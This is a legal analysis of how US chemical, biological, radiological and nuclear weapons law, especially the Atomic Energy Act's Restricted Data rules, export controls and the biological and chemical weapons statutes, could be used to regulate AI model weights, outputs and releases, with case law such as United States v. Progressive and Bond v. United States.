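# Using US chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear law to regulate AI: legal basis and limits

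## What weapons law controls, and how it could reach AI

United States law controls chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons through statutes that Congress passed at different times for different kinds of weapons. The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear materials, other radioactive materials and nuclear secrets. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 make it a crime to produce or keep those weapons. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people, Congress passed a law regulating who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Commerce Department's export rules also restrict trade in goods, software and technology that could help a foreign weapons program.

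The weapons statutes all predate the large AI models now on the market. They are linked to AI by concern about uplift, the added ability a person gains toward a harmful task by using an AI model rather than other available means. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the suggestion that frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability available at the time) may soon help terrorist groups or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. Another firm, HSF Kramer (2026), sees signs that federal oversight increasingly runs through existing legal authorities and informal coordination. It therefore matters which existing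 powers permit the government to demand information from an AI developer, require a license, or stop a release.

### Where an agency gets its power

A federal agency has only the power that Congress has delegated to it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to make state regulators follow its rules on the depreciation of telephone equipment when they set prices for service within their own states. The Communications Act withheld that power, and the Court held that the FCC could not override the states merely because it thought this would best serve federal policy. Likewise, officials at the Commerce Department or the Department of Energy who worry about an AI model can act only if a statute covers the case, however serious the worry. Even then, the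 Constitution may prevent them from acting. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds significant constraints on both the licensing of models and the classification of AI research.

The five relevant kinds of legal instrument differ in who makes them, how quickly they can change, and what happens to people who ignore them.

A *statute* is an act of Congress, such as the Atomic Energy Act. That Act defines a category of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material called Restricted Data. It treats this information as secret from the moment it exists and prohibits its disclosure. Only Congress can change the definition.

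A *regulation* is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. The 2002 law tells the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to establish safeguards that keep listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, away from terrorists and other criminals. The regulations HHS has written under that provision are narrower and, according to Bullock and colleagues, set out how HHS approves the transfer of a select agent from one institution to another. When a statute is broader than the regulations under it, the agency can try to extend its rules without a new law from Congress, although a court may decide that the agency has read the statute too broadly.

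An *executive order* is an instruction from the President to the agencies. Unless the Constitution gives the President the power, the order can only direct how agencies use authority they already have. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the White House science office to write a framework that would encourage DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers, so that terrorists could not buy the means to make a biological weapon. The order did not bind the companies directly, but recipients of federal research funding would have to follow the framework. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and President Trump revoked this one.

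A *license requirement* forbids an act until an agency has approved it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers such requirements under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Most exports under the EAR need no license. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey 2025) cites figures for 2019 in which about 83 percent of US exports by value fell under the EAR but only 0.4 percent required a license. The CBRN example is the catch-all control, which requires a license for any item under the EAR, even one on no control list, if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that it will serve a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program. BIS can also impose the requirement by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public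 comment that new regulations normally need.

A *criminal prohibition* is enforced after the fact, and nobody can apply for permission to do what it bans. Section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organization in doing so. Section 229 contains a similar ban for chemical weapons. Unlike a license requirement, which a company must meet before it acts, a criminal statute puts the burden on the prosecutor, who must prove what the defendant knew.

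### Weights, access and open release

Massey divides AI into computing power, data and algorithms. Applying the law requires a slightly finer division. A developer trains a model by running a very large body of text and other material, the training data, through specialized chips. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the working model together with its architecture. Weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Outputs are the answers the model gives.

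A developer can make a model available to others in two ways. One is model access, where users send prompts over the internet and receive answers but never hold the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States while companies around the world use the models through the cloud. A developer that provides access can also withdraw it. Anthropic switched off two models for every user late on June 12, 2026, after the Commerce Department demanded a license for any foreign use of them. The department lifted that restriction on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

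Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. It is the form of release that a developer can least correct afterwards, because the developer cannot recall the copies and anyone who has one can modify it, including by training away its refusals. It is also the form that existing export controls reach least. The EAR generally do not apply to software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Massey adds that downloading open software requires no transaction, while much of US national security law on technology depends on a transaction that the government can review.

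### What CBRN law attaches to

CBRN law regulates materials and facilities, information, transfers, and assistance to weapons efforts. Each has a rough counterpart in AI, though some counterparts fit much better than others.

Weapons law has controlled *materials and facilities* the longest. The Atomic Energy Act regulates nuclear material, the select-agent program regulates possession of pathogens and toxins, and BIS licenses the production and import of certain chemicals. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip, a manufactured object that inspectors can count. But a chip is not fissile, toxic or infectious, so none of the materials statutes covers it, and the government has had to control chips as exports instead. Chips also differ from nuclear material because a customer can rent a chip's computing power without possessing the chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and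 colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about Chinese AI developers who had rented computing power this way through data centers abroad.

Weapons law that controls information is mainly nuclear law, and the AI counterparts of that information are training data and outputs. A training set that contained Restricted Data would be the simple case, since the Atomic Energy Act already forbids disclosing it. Outputs are a harder case. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced model might infer Restricted Data from public sources, even if it was not designed for nuclear work. How the Act would treat that model's weights is even less clear, since the model could reveal the secret on request but no person could find it by reading the weights. The select-agent regulations do not raise this problem, because they govern the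 movement of pathogens and not knowledge about them.

Export law controls *transfers*, a concept that fits chips and weights fairly well. The EAR cover software and data as well as goods. They also cover deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A company that sends a weights file to a customer abroad has moved an identifiable thing across a border. Model access is harder to classify. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the running of the model to produce an answer, or the capability itself. The regulations did not address this question when officials first had to decide it.

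*Assistance* is the broadest of the four and the closest match for model access and outputs, since answering a user's questions is a service and the answer may help. Criminal law bans assisting a biological or chemical weapons effort, and the EAR require US persons, including companies, to get a license before they "support" the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Support" includes any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist or benefit the effort. All these provisions are hard to apply to AI because they require knowledge. A supplier who ships equipment to a suspect laboratory can look up the buyer, but a developer with millions of users will rarely know that a particular one is working on a weapon, and releasing weights to the public involves no identified recipient.

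### The 2024 ranking of existing powers

The memo by Bullock and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to sort these powers by usefulness. It measures them against a full regime of "AI Oversight", under which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and the creation of the models, and license their dissemination. Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing law could not support the complete regime, which would almost certainly need new legislation. They add that, in the vast majority of cases, presidents should not create a licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress.

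The list below covers eleven groups of legal authorities, from most to least relevant. It is deliberately broad and includes some powers that the government is unlikely ever to use to regulate AI.

| Place | Authority | What it offers | Likelihood of use, as of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act (DPA) | Information from industry; priority for government contracts; subsidies | In use; further use reasonably likely |
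| 2 | Export Administration Regulations | Licenses for exports, including software and data | In use; further use likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Limits on foreign transactions in a declared emergency | IEEPA in use, with further use possible |
| 4 | Federal funding conditions | Safety terms in contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
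| 5 | Federal Trade Commission consumer protection | Industry studies; cases against unfair or deceptive practices | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| 6 | Review of foreign investment | Power to block or unwind deals | Unlikely to serve oversight directly |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Ban on disclosing Restricted Data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright law | Limits on training data | Unlikely to serve oversight directly |
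| 9 | Antitrust law | Room for companies to cooperate on safety | Unlikely to serve oversight directly |
| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Criminal bans and court injunctions | Unlikely |
| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program | Safeguards on access to pathogens and toxins | Unlikely |

The statutes that deal most directly with weapons of mass destruction thus rank seventh, tenth and eleventh, with the biological and chemical ones below copyright. These low ranks reflect legal obstacles and have little to do with how grave the danger is. An attempt to license models under the Atomic Energy Act could run into the First Amendment. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for a civil suit under the biological or chemical weapons statutes to stop the release of a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and weapons uses. HHS reads its authority over select agents narrowly, and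 courts would probably strike down a model-licensing scheme based on that authority alone.

The powers at the top of the table are general economic ones, which let officials question or restrict a company without first showing that anyone intends to build a weapon. Weapons law also enters that part of the table, because the catch-all controls in the export rules apply to nuclear, chemical and biological end uses. Trade law is therefore the most promising route for acting on a CBRN concern about a model. Massey states this more confidently than the memo does. He reads ECRA as letting the President regulate what US persons do with AI models anywhere in the world once the activity relates to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and he thinks the connection is easy to draw. That may be right for a developer who works with a known weapons program, but it is much less obvious for one who sells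 a general-purpose assistant to the public.

The ranking estimates only how useful a power would be and how likely officials are to use it. Bullock and colleagues declined to predict which uses would survive a lawsuit, because they thought too much would depend on the details.

Events since July 2024 have tested the order of the list. The DPA ranked first partly because the Biden administration was using it to make developers report on their most capable models, but that program rested on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The case for ranking export controls highly has grown stronger, because the June 2026 order against Anthropic applied them to commercial models already in use. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) reports, however, that the letter invoked laws about foreign military intelligence, not the CBRN catch-alls. Ten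 days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary review of frontier models before release and, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out, disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration's stated preference is still for voluntary measures. When the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies on September 29, the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

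The memo's main conclusion, that a full regime needs a statute, has held up better than its ordering of the parts. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial frontier AI proposals, but none had become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

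## Nuclear and radiological law: secret information and licensed materials

The Atomic Energy Act comes closer than any other CBRN statute to regulating the content of an AI model's answers, because it controls information as well as materials. Congress passed the first version in 1946. That law moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission but, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, kept the wartime bomb project's rigid controls on information. The 1954 Act that replaced it remains in force. The Commission no longer exists. According to a note in the current text, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act* (2025), its functions passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear activity, and to what is now the Department of Energy, which is responsible for weapons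 information.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act give Restricted Data a very wide meaning, covering "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them. The Code's *Control of Information* provisions require officials to declassify whatever they can publish without "undue risk to the common defense and security".

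Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides that it should. Restricted Data need no such decision, no matter who produces them, which is why lawyers call them "born secret". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the category includes private and academic research, and that Congress widened it in 1954 to cover the design of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture and use.

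The definition of Restricted Data also has no exception for information that is already public. Unlike published software under the export rules, a fact available in a library can remain controlled if nobody has declassified it. The government has declassified a great deal, partly to promote civilian nuclear power, so an ordinary question about how reactors work raises no legal problem. The doubtful cases for AI mostly concern weapons.

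### The offenses and the power to seek an injunction

The main secrecy offense is in 42 U.S.C. § 2274, *Communication of Restricted Data*. It applies to anyone who, lawfully or not, has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to any person. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. The data may be in a document, a photograph, a "model", an instrument or "information". Congress presumably had physical models in mind in 1954, but "information" is broad enough that the meaning of "model" hardly matters.

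Disclosure alone is not a crime under this section. The prosecutor must also prove one of two states of mind:

- *Intent.* The person meant to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.
- *Reason to believe.* The person had reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to do either of those things. The maximum is ten years in prison or a fine of $50,000, or both.

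A foreign advantage is enough under either heading, so the government does not have to show that the United States would suffer any harm.

Section 2275 punishes people who acquire Restricted Data with the same hostile intent, which would cover a foreign agent who got a chatbot to reveal it. Section 2277, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, has had less attention and may fit some AI developers better. It covers current and former contractors of any federal agency, and their employees, who knowingly communicate Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it. Several leading AI developers have held federal contracts. The person disclosing the data must know or have reason to believe that they are Restricted Data, but the prosecutor need not prove anything about injury or foreign advantage. However, the penalty is only a fine, and it is unclear whether the section reaches a contractor whose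 disclosure is unrelated to its government work.

The government can also act before a disclosure happens. Section 2280 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction once the responsible agency judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The government does not have to charge anyone with a crime first. This is probably the most important power in the Act for a developer about to release a model, and the government's best-known use of it was against a magazine.

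### United States v. Progressive

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly, prepared to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner with no security clearance. Morland had pieced together his account from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy stifled public debate without protecting the country. Energy Department officials saw a draft, said it contained Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

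Judge Robert Warren set out the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, in an opinion dated March 28, 1979. He had issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, after hearing both sides, and scheduled a fuller hearing for a week later.

The government accepted that much of the science was public but argued that combining the pieces created something secret. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article by Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson on how the Act might apply to AI, quotes the government's claim that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". *The United States vs. The Progressive* reprints extracts from experts' sworn statements on both sides. One expert considered the *Progressive* article more comprehensive and accurate than anything in the public literature. Another found that a reader could work out everything in it from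 well-known physical principles. These statements are compatible, because an article can follow from known physics and still be the first to publish the result.

*Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report from the time, describes the judge's last-minute plea for the magazine to withhold the secret material voluntarily. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating, transmitting or disclosing under the Act. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He accepted that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but he preferred that risk to the risk of contributing to a nuclear war by wrongly allowing it.

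The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction in June, after they learned that closely related reports had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory's library. He heard argument in private on June 12, and refused. The government argued that someone had declassified the reports by mistake.

The government dropped the case because the information came out elsewhere. In September 1979, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the two appeals on October 1 without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive ran Morland's article on the cover of its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the combination theory was right or whether the injunction was constitutional.

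### Applying the offense to AI

Section 2274 has four elements: a person with possession or control, Restricted Data, a communication, and a guilty state of mind. The cases below apply these elements to a closed model, open weights, and a developer that has warned the public.

**A closed model answers a weapons question.** Suppose a user asks a model over the internet and gets a correct answer about weapon design that the government has never declassified. If a court accepts the combination theory, the data element is probably satisfied even if every ingredient came from public sources. Communication is also fairly easy to show, because the answer went to an individual. But a person must have communicated it. The Act defines "person" to cover individuals, companies and governments, and a model is none of these, so the government would have to attribute the answer to the developer. It would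 then have to identify what the developer possessed beforehand. If the training data contained a leaked secret, the developer had it all along. If the model worked out the answer on request, the secret may not have existed until then, and perhaps no employee ever saw it.

A prosecution would most likely fail on the mental element. The developer has no wish to help a foreign power and knows nothing about this user. The mental element would be easier to prove if the Energy Department told the developer that its model gives such answers and the developer left it running, or if the developer had already linked the account to a foreign weapons program. Notice from the government would also give the Attorney General a good basis for an injunction. The injunction could be narrow, since the developer can block a category of answers without withdrawing the model.

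**A developer publishes weights from which users can extract the answer.** The communication is a single deliberate act by identifiable people. If printing an article discloses its contents, posting a file for anyone to download surely discloses its contents too. The data element is harder to prove, because the file contains numbers that no reader could interpret. The government would argue that the file is still information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, since anyone who runs it can retrieve the secret.

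State of mind would be easier to prove here than for the closed model, because a developer that publishes weights knows that people in every country will download them, and the government has to show only a foreign advantage. It must still prove that the developer had reason to believe the secret was in the weights. The government would need an injunction before release, because afterwards there would be nothing left to protect, which was its position in September 1979. People who later copied the weights to other sites would also be communicating the data, but their state of mind would be even harder to prove.

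**A developer has publicly warned of the risk.** A warning reveals no secret information, so it is relevant only to the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models had come substantially closer to posing real CBRN risks, which the company had first described about a year earlier. They suggest that such statements make it easier to show that a developer had reason to believe its model could injure the United States.

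The statute requires reason to believe that particular data *will* be used to cause injury or give a foreign advantage, so a general warning that some future model *might* help someone is not enough. A warning that comes with safeguards could even help the defense. Internal test results would be much better evidence, because a developer that found its own model giving apparently accurate weapons information, and released it unchanged, would have specific knowledge of the problem. Relying on public warnings as evidence would also give companies a reason to stop issuing them.

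### Can a model itself be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the model itself, or perhaps only the weights responsible, may be secret from the moment training encoded the information. They suggest that only the outputs would be secret if the developer can reliably stop the model from revealing the information. Open models would therefore face greater legal risk than closed ones, because they are extremely difficult to filter.

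They support the argument with the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. They reason that models become more likely to produce Restricted Data as they approach the general ability of a physics undergraduate.

The Phillips example works well for outputs but less well for models. The government classified Phillips's paper but not Phillips himself, who presumably could have written it again. A model that has memorized a secret document resembles the paper, while a model that can work out a design from general physics is more like Phillips. Both models might give the same answer, and researchers may find it hard to tell them apart. The Act uses the word "data", and applying it to an ability would stretch its meaning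 considerably.

The treatment of filters is also hard to reconcile with the doctrine. If information is born secret, its status is fixed when it is created, and a filter added later affects only whether anyone discloses it. Closed weights that incorporated Restricted Data would therefore be just as secret as open ones. The developer could be communicating Restricted Data whenever it gave the file to an engineer or a cloud company, although it would rarely have the guilty state of mind. Courts may hesitate to adopt a reading that turns ordinary company files into nuclear secrets without anyone at the company being able to tell.

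A developer may also have no reliable way to learn that its model has revealed classified information, unless the Energy Department tests the model or the developer receives some other official notice. A model's detailed answer about weapon design may be wrong, and only someone with access to the classified facts can tell for sure. Publicly confirming that the answer is correct would itself disclose the secret.

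Zhang and Henderson rely heavily on the *Progressive* opinion for their analysis of intent. They read it as largely assuming that the magazine had the required "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. A similar approach to AI would remove the prosecutor's biggest difficulty. But the Energy Department had directly told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data, and most developers have received no comparable notice. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* more cautiously says that it may be difficult to establish in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used in this way.

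The opinion is also weak authority. A district court's decision does not bind other judges, and a preliminary injunction rests on an early estimate of who will win. In his June ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, Warren described the national-security exception to the rule against prior restraint (stopping speech before it happens) as "extremely narrow". Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that the March opinion still provides precedent for classification decisions, which is true only in the sense that a later judge may find it persuasive. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the opinion is not binding but still see a "high chance" of liability for a model that synthesizes nuclear information from public sources. That estimate looks too high for a closed model because of the mental element, but it is more plausible for a developer that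 publishes weights after an official warning.

A licensing scheme based on the same provisions would depart further from current practice. *Existing Authorities* describes how one might work. The Energy Department already issues permits for access to Restricted Data under Part 725 of its regulations. It could issue a rule declaring that models which fail specified safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, and require their developers to hold permits. But the current permits are for people who ask to see secrets the government already has, while the new ones would apply to companies that aren't seeking secrets and may not have any. Mark and Scher regard the Act as a useful precedent for a future law on classifying AI research, but they find that no agency has standing authority to classify such research now.

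### Part 810 and assistance to foreign nuclear programs

The Act also restricts Americans from helping foreign nuclear programs, even when no secret information is involved. Section 57b makes it unlawful, without authorization, to take part directly or indirectly in producing special nuclear material abroad. The Energy Department applies this through Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers technical data and assistance, including training and consulting. The rule also covers civilian work such as reactor design and fuel fabrication, because a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium.

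Part 810 sorts activities by destination and sensitivity. Many transfers to countries on an approved list have general authorization, so a company can proceed and report them afterwards. Transfers to countries not on the list, including China, need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy, who must find that the activity is not "inimical to the interest of the United States". Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific approval for any destination. Part 810 also has a version of the deemed-export rule, which can cover foreign employees in the United States.

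These rules fit a specialized AI product quite well. If an American reactor company trained a model on its own design files and offered it to a utility abroad, the model's answers could transfer the company's technology just as an engineer's advice would. The government would not have to prove that anyone meant to injure the United States, though criminal penalties require a willful violation.

A general-purpose model is mostly outside Part 810, because the rules exempt publicly available information and the results of fundamental research. An answer drawn from textbooks would qualify for the exemption. The regulations do not address a model that combines public facts into an unpublished reactor design, so the treatment of that design is less certain. *Progressive* raised the same problem, but public availability, which is a defense under Part 810, does not by itself take information out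 of the Restricted Data category.

### Why radioactive-material licenses barely touch software

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The main legal defense is to license the material. The NRC issues licenses to possess, use and transfer it, and many states issue them instead under agreements with the NRC. Applicants must show suitable training, premises and equipment. Larger and more dangerous quantities also require background checks and physical security.

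These rules all apply to physical things. The U.S. Code defines "byproduct material", the category that includes most medical and industrial sources, by listing radioactive substances such as reactor products, ore wastes and radium-226, so it doesn't include software. The definitions of nuclear facilities cover equipment and specially designed component parts, which might include a control system built for a particular reactor. The NRC can also ask a licensee how it uses software in licensed work. Neither the definitions nor that power gives the agency authority over a company that offers a general-purpose model to the public.

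The information rules do not clearly fill this gap. Data about handling or dispersing a radioactive medical source do not concern special nuclear material or, on the usual understanding, an atomic weapon. The government could argue that the Act's definitions, read literally, cover radiological weapons. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device "utilizing atomic energy" whose principal purpose is use as a weapon, and atomic energy includes energy released by "nuclear transformation", which could describe radioactive decay. That reading would bring data about radiological weapons into the Restricted Data category, but it would stretch a definition that Congress wrote with nuclear explosives in mind.

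Material licensing, unlike secrecy, still works after the information is public. Phillips drew this conclusion from his design and wanted it to persuade the government to put stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if ordinary people have access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, policy should perhaps concentrate on later steps toward a weapon.

### Whether the Act displaces state AI laws

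The Act may also affect AI by limiting what states can do. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress sometimes preempts state law explicitly. Courts may also find that federal law leaves no room for state rules in an entire field, or that a particular state rule conflicts with a federal one.

Zhang and Henderson apply the idea to SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", including mass casualties from CBRN weapons, and would have let the state sue them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so its nuclear provisions targeted novel or non-public information. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act already regulates that information.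 Because the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws, they think the federal government may already have exclusive authority over nuclear information risks.

Two provisions of the Act make it difficult to base a claim of exclusive federal authority on the Act's silence, though neither settles the matter for AI. U.S. Code section 2279 provides that the secrecy offenses "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". A court might read "other laws" to mean only federal laws, but the provision contains no such limit. Section 2021(k) preserves state power to regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards.

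The leading Supreme Court cases all concern nuclear facilities and materials:

- *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The Court said that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers given to the states. It nevertheless upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants, because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic.
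- *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). A jury had awarded $10 million in punitive damages over plutonium contamination of a worker. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal nuclear law did not rule out such awards.
- *English v. General Electric* (1990). The Court unanimously let a nuclear worker who had reported safety problems sue her employer under state law. A state law would enter the federal field only if it had a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiological safety.
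- *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). The Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Three of the six justices in the majority declined to examine whether the legislature's real motive was nuclear safety.

These decisions define the federal field as radiation safety in nuclear operations and leave states considerable room around it. A law about AI developers does not regulate how anyone runs a reactor or stores plutonium. *Silkwood* also helps a state that wants to make a developer pay for harm, which was part of SB 1047's approach. The better precedent for Zhang and Henderson is a case outside nuclear law, *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), in which the Court held that federal law left no room for a state to prosecute sedition against the United States. A state that made it a crime to disclose nuclear secrets would face the same objection, but a state that asked developers to take precautions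 against mass deaths could answer that it was protecting its residents, a traditional state responsibility.

The preemption argument is weaker against California's later statute, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns, much as state law did for the worker in *English*. None of these duties requires a license or prohibits the release of a model.

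State and federal law could still conflict over a particular disclosure, because a company whose tests had produced Restricted Data could not lawfully publish the details to satisfy SB 53. But SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so they could usually obey both. Even a successful challenge under the Atomic Energy Act would affect only SB 53's nuclear provisions, and perhaps its radiological ones, so developers would still have to meet its requirements on chemical and biological weapons.

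## Biological and chemical law: possession, assistance and intent

Biological and chemical weapons law has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and much of the relevant science appears in open journals. The main statutes punish people for holding dangerous materials without a peaceful purpose and for helping others make weapons. AI developers rarely hold pathogens or toxic chemicals, so the provisions on helping others matter most to them. Those provisions all require a guilty state of mind.

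### The statutes and their mental elements

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 175(a) | Making, acquiring or holding a biological agent, toxin or delivery system as a weapon; assisting a foreign state or organization to do so | Anyone, including abroad if the offender or victim is a US national | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful |
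| 18 U.S.C. § 175(b) | Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Anyone | Knowledge of the possession |
| 18 U.S.C. § 229 | Making, holding or using a chemical weapon; assisting any person to do so "in any way" | Anyone, with similar reach abroad | Knowledge |
| 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Anyone | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to |
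| Select agent rules, 42 U.S.C. § 262a | Holding, using or transferring listed pathogens and toxins without registration | Laboratories and the people who work in them | None for civil penalties; more for crimes |

Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act to implement the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The original text did not cover attempts. Congress added attempts, threats and conspiracies in 1996, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. In October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks, it added a lesser offense in section 175(b), with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, compared with life for the main offense. The Act also disclaims any intent to "restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development", and any AI developer accused under it would surely cite that language in its defense.

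The assistance clause in section 175 covers help to "a foreign state or any organization", and the federal criminal code defines an organization as a person other than an individual. The clause therefore does not cover someone who helps a lone attacker. The prosecutor would have to use the general law on aiding and abetting, which requires the helper to intend that the crime succeed.

Section 229 has no such gap, since it covers help to "any person". It also lets the government seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and the government needs to show only that the violation probably happened. The definition of a chemical weapon depends heavily on intent. It covers any toxic chemical and its precursors, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose.

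Congress enacted section 842(p) in 1999, after several years of official concern about bomb-making manuals on the internet. Its wording fits a model's answers better than that of sections 175 and 229, because it applies to distributing information "by any means". But its mental element is hard to satisfy. Jarrett Smith, a soldier who pleaded guilty under the section in 2020, had given bomb-making instructions online, including to an undercover agent. An AI company rarely knows as much about a user as Smith knew about the people he instructed.

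### *Bond v. United States* and the limits of a broad definition

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far section 229 extends. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend. Over several months she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison.

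All nine justices ruled in her favor. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, said that courts should not read a federal statute as taking over ordinary local crime from the states unless Congress has clearly said so. He found section 229 unclear, partly because its literal definition leads to absurd results, such as treating a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar as possessing a chemical weapon. He reasoned that an ordinary person would not describe Bond's feud as chemical warfare, and concluded that the statute did not cover it. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought that the text plainly did cover it and that applying it to Bond was unconstitutional.

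The decision gives little protection to a developer whose customer makes a real weapon. Someone who prepares a nerve agent to kill a crowd commits the crime Congress meant to punish, and so does anyone who knowingly helps. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction for biological weapons in *United States v. Le* (2018), when it upheld the section 175 conviction of a New York man who had tried to buy ricin online.

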